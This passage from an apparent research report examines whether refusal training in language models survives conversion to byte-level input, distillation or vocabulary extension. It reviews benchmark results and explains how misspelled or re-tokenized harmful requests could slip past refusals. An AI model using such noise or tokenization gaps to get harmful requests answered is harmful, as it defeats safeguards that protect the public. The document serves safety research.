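The weights are added only in the transformer layers that the models share. With no further training, this raised Bolmo's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the instruction-trained Olmo 3's 66.9%. Neither IFEval nor any other benchmark in Bolmo's evaluation suite measures refusal. The version of Olmo 3 used here was trained with reinforcement learning to follow instructions, so the experiment can't show whether safety training would transfer as well.

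The method leaves Bolmo's small networks as they were in the base model, so it works only if the newly trained layers still fit them. Minixhofer and colleagues found that the layers usually fit, especially in larger models. If safety training changed the original model's embeddings as well as its transformer layers, the method would leave out the changes to the embeddings.

Bao and colleagues applied distillation to their byte-reading Llama model, which answered 77,000 prompts and learned from the predictions of a teacher model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Its general-knowledge score rose from 52.5% to 54.6%, compared with 59.7% for the teacher. They report results only on knowledge and reasoning tests, not on refusal or instruction-following. They applied distillation to the version that still writes tokens. Teaching it to write bytes would require more training on ordinary web text, which might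 weaken refusals, just as the second stage weakened robustness.

The original 27-billion-parameter model generated the dialogues that its byte version trained on, so any refusals in them would carry over. But general conversation made up only about 3% of the training text, and the rest consisted of encyclopedia articles, dictionary exercises and coding sessions. After conversion, the model also did not follow a style guide in its system prompt, the text a developer uses to set a model's behaviour. The main comparison of the two versions covers mathematics, code, exams, instruction-following and long documents, but not refusal.

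In a small test across 22 languages, a model converted from subwords to bytes copied a sentence correctly in every language, so it could still read and write the scripts. But it correctly answered only 13 of 22 simple questions about capital cities without step-by-step reasoning, whereas the original model answered all of them. When asked in Hindi for the capital of India, it replied "Hindi". The researchers attribute the errors to the training data, which was only in Chinese and English. The figures are rough because there were so few questions, but the test shows that trained behaviour can survive unevenly, so a developer couldn't assume that refusals in Hindi had survived such a conversion.

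### Adding tokens to a vocabulary

Extending a model's vocabulary is a smaller change than switching to bytes, but it raises the same question about refusals. To compare with their byte-level models, Minixhofer and colleagues extended the vocabulary of OLMo 2 1B to 200,000 and 400,000 tokens, adding tokens that can span several words. They estimated starting embeddings for the new tokens and continued training. The larger vocabulary made the model faster and preserved most of its performance, up to the point where calculating a probability for every token took too much computation.

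These studies measured task performance and efficiency, not refusal. Extending a vocabulary, like deleting the token "enguin" from Llama 3's, changes the canonical segmentation of many requests. The tokenizer then encodes ordinary text partly with tokens that never appeared in a refusal example. Training after the extension may teach the model what the new tokens mean, but it doesn't necessarily teach it to refuse harmful requests that contain them.

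### Why reading noisy text is not enough

HellaSwag measures whether a model can still follow a passage after its spelling changes. A refusal also requires the model to recognize the request as harmful and to act on that. Better reading can even increase the risk, as a simple formula shows:

share of harmful requests answered usefully = share understood × share of those not refused

Suppose a model understands 50% of heavily misspelled requests and refuses 60% of the ones it understands. It then gives useful answers to 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all the misspelled requests. If a byte-level model understands 80% and refuses at the same rate, that share rises to 32%. To keep the share at 20%, the byte-level model would have to refuse 75% of the requests it understands.

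Aswal and Jaiswal's results suggest that a model can detect a harmful request and still not refuse it, since Llama 3 often answered misspelled requests that its middle layers still represented as harmful. A byte-level model could have the same problem, because its refusals also depend on how safety training changed its later layers.

The noise in these tests is also random, whereas someone trying to get past a refusal can keep the spellings that work. A model can often choose the right ending for a passage even after misreading several words, but a refusal may depend on a single word. The H-Nets in the original noise test had no refusal training, so the test could not measure whether noise weakens refusals.
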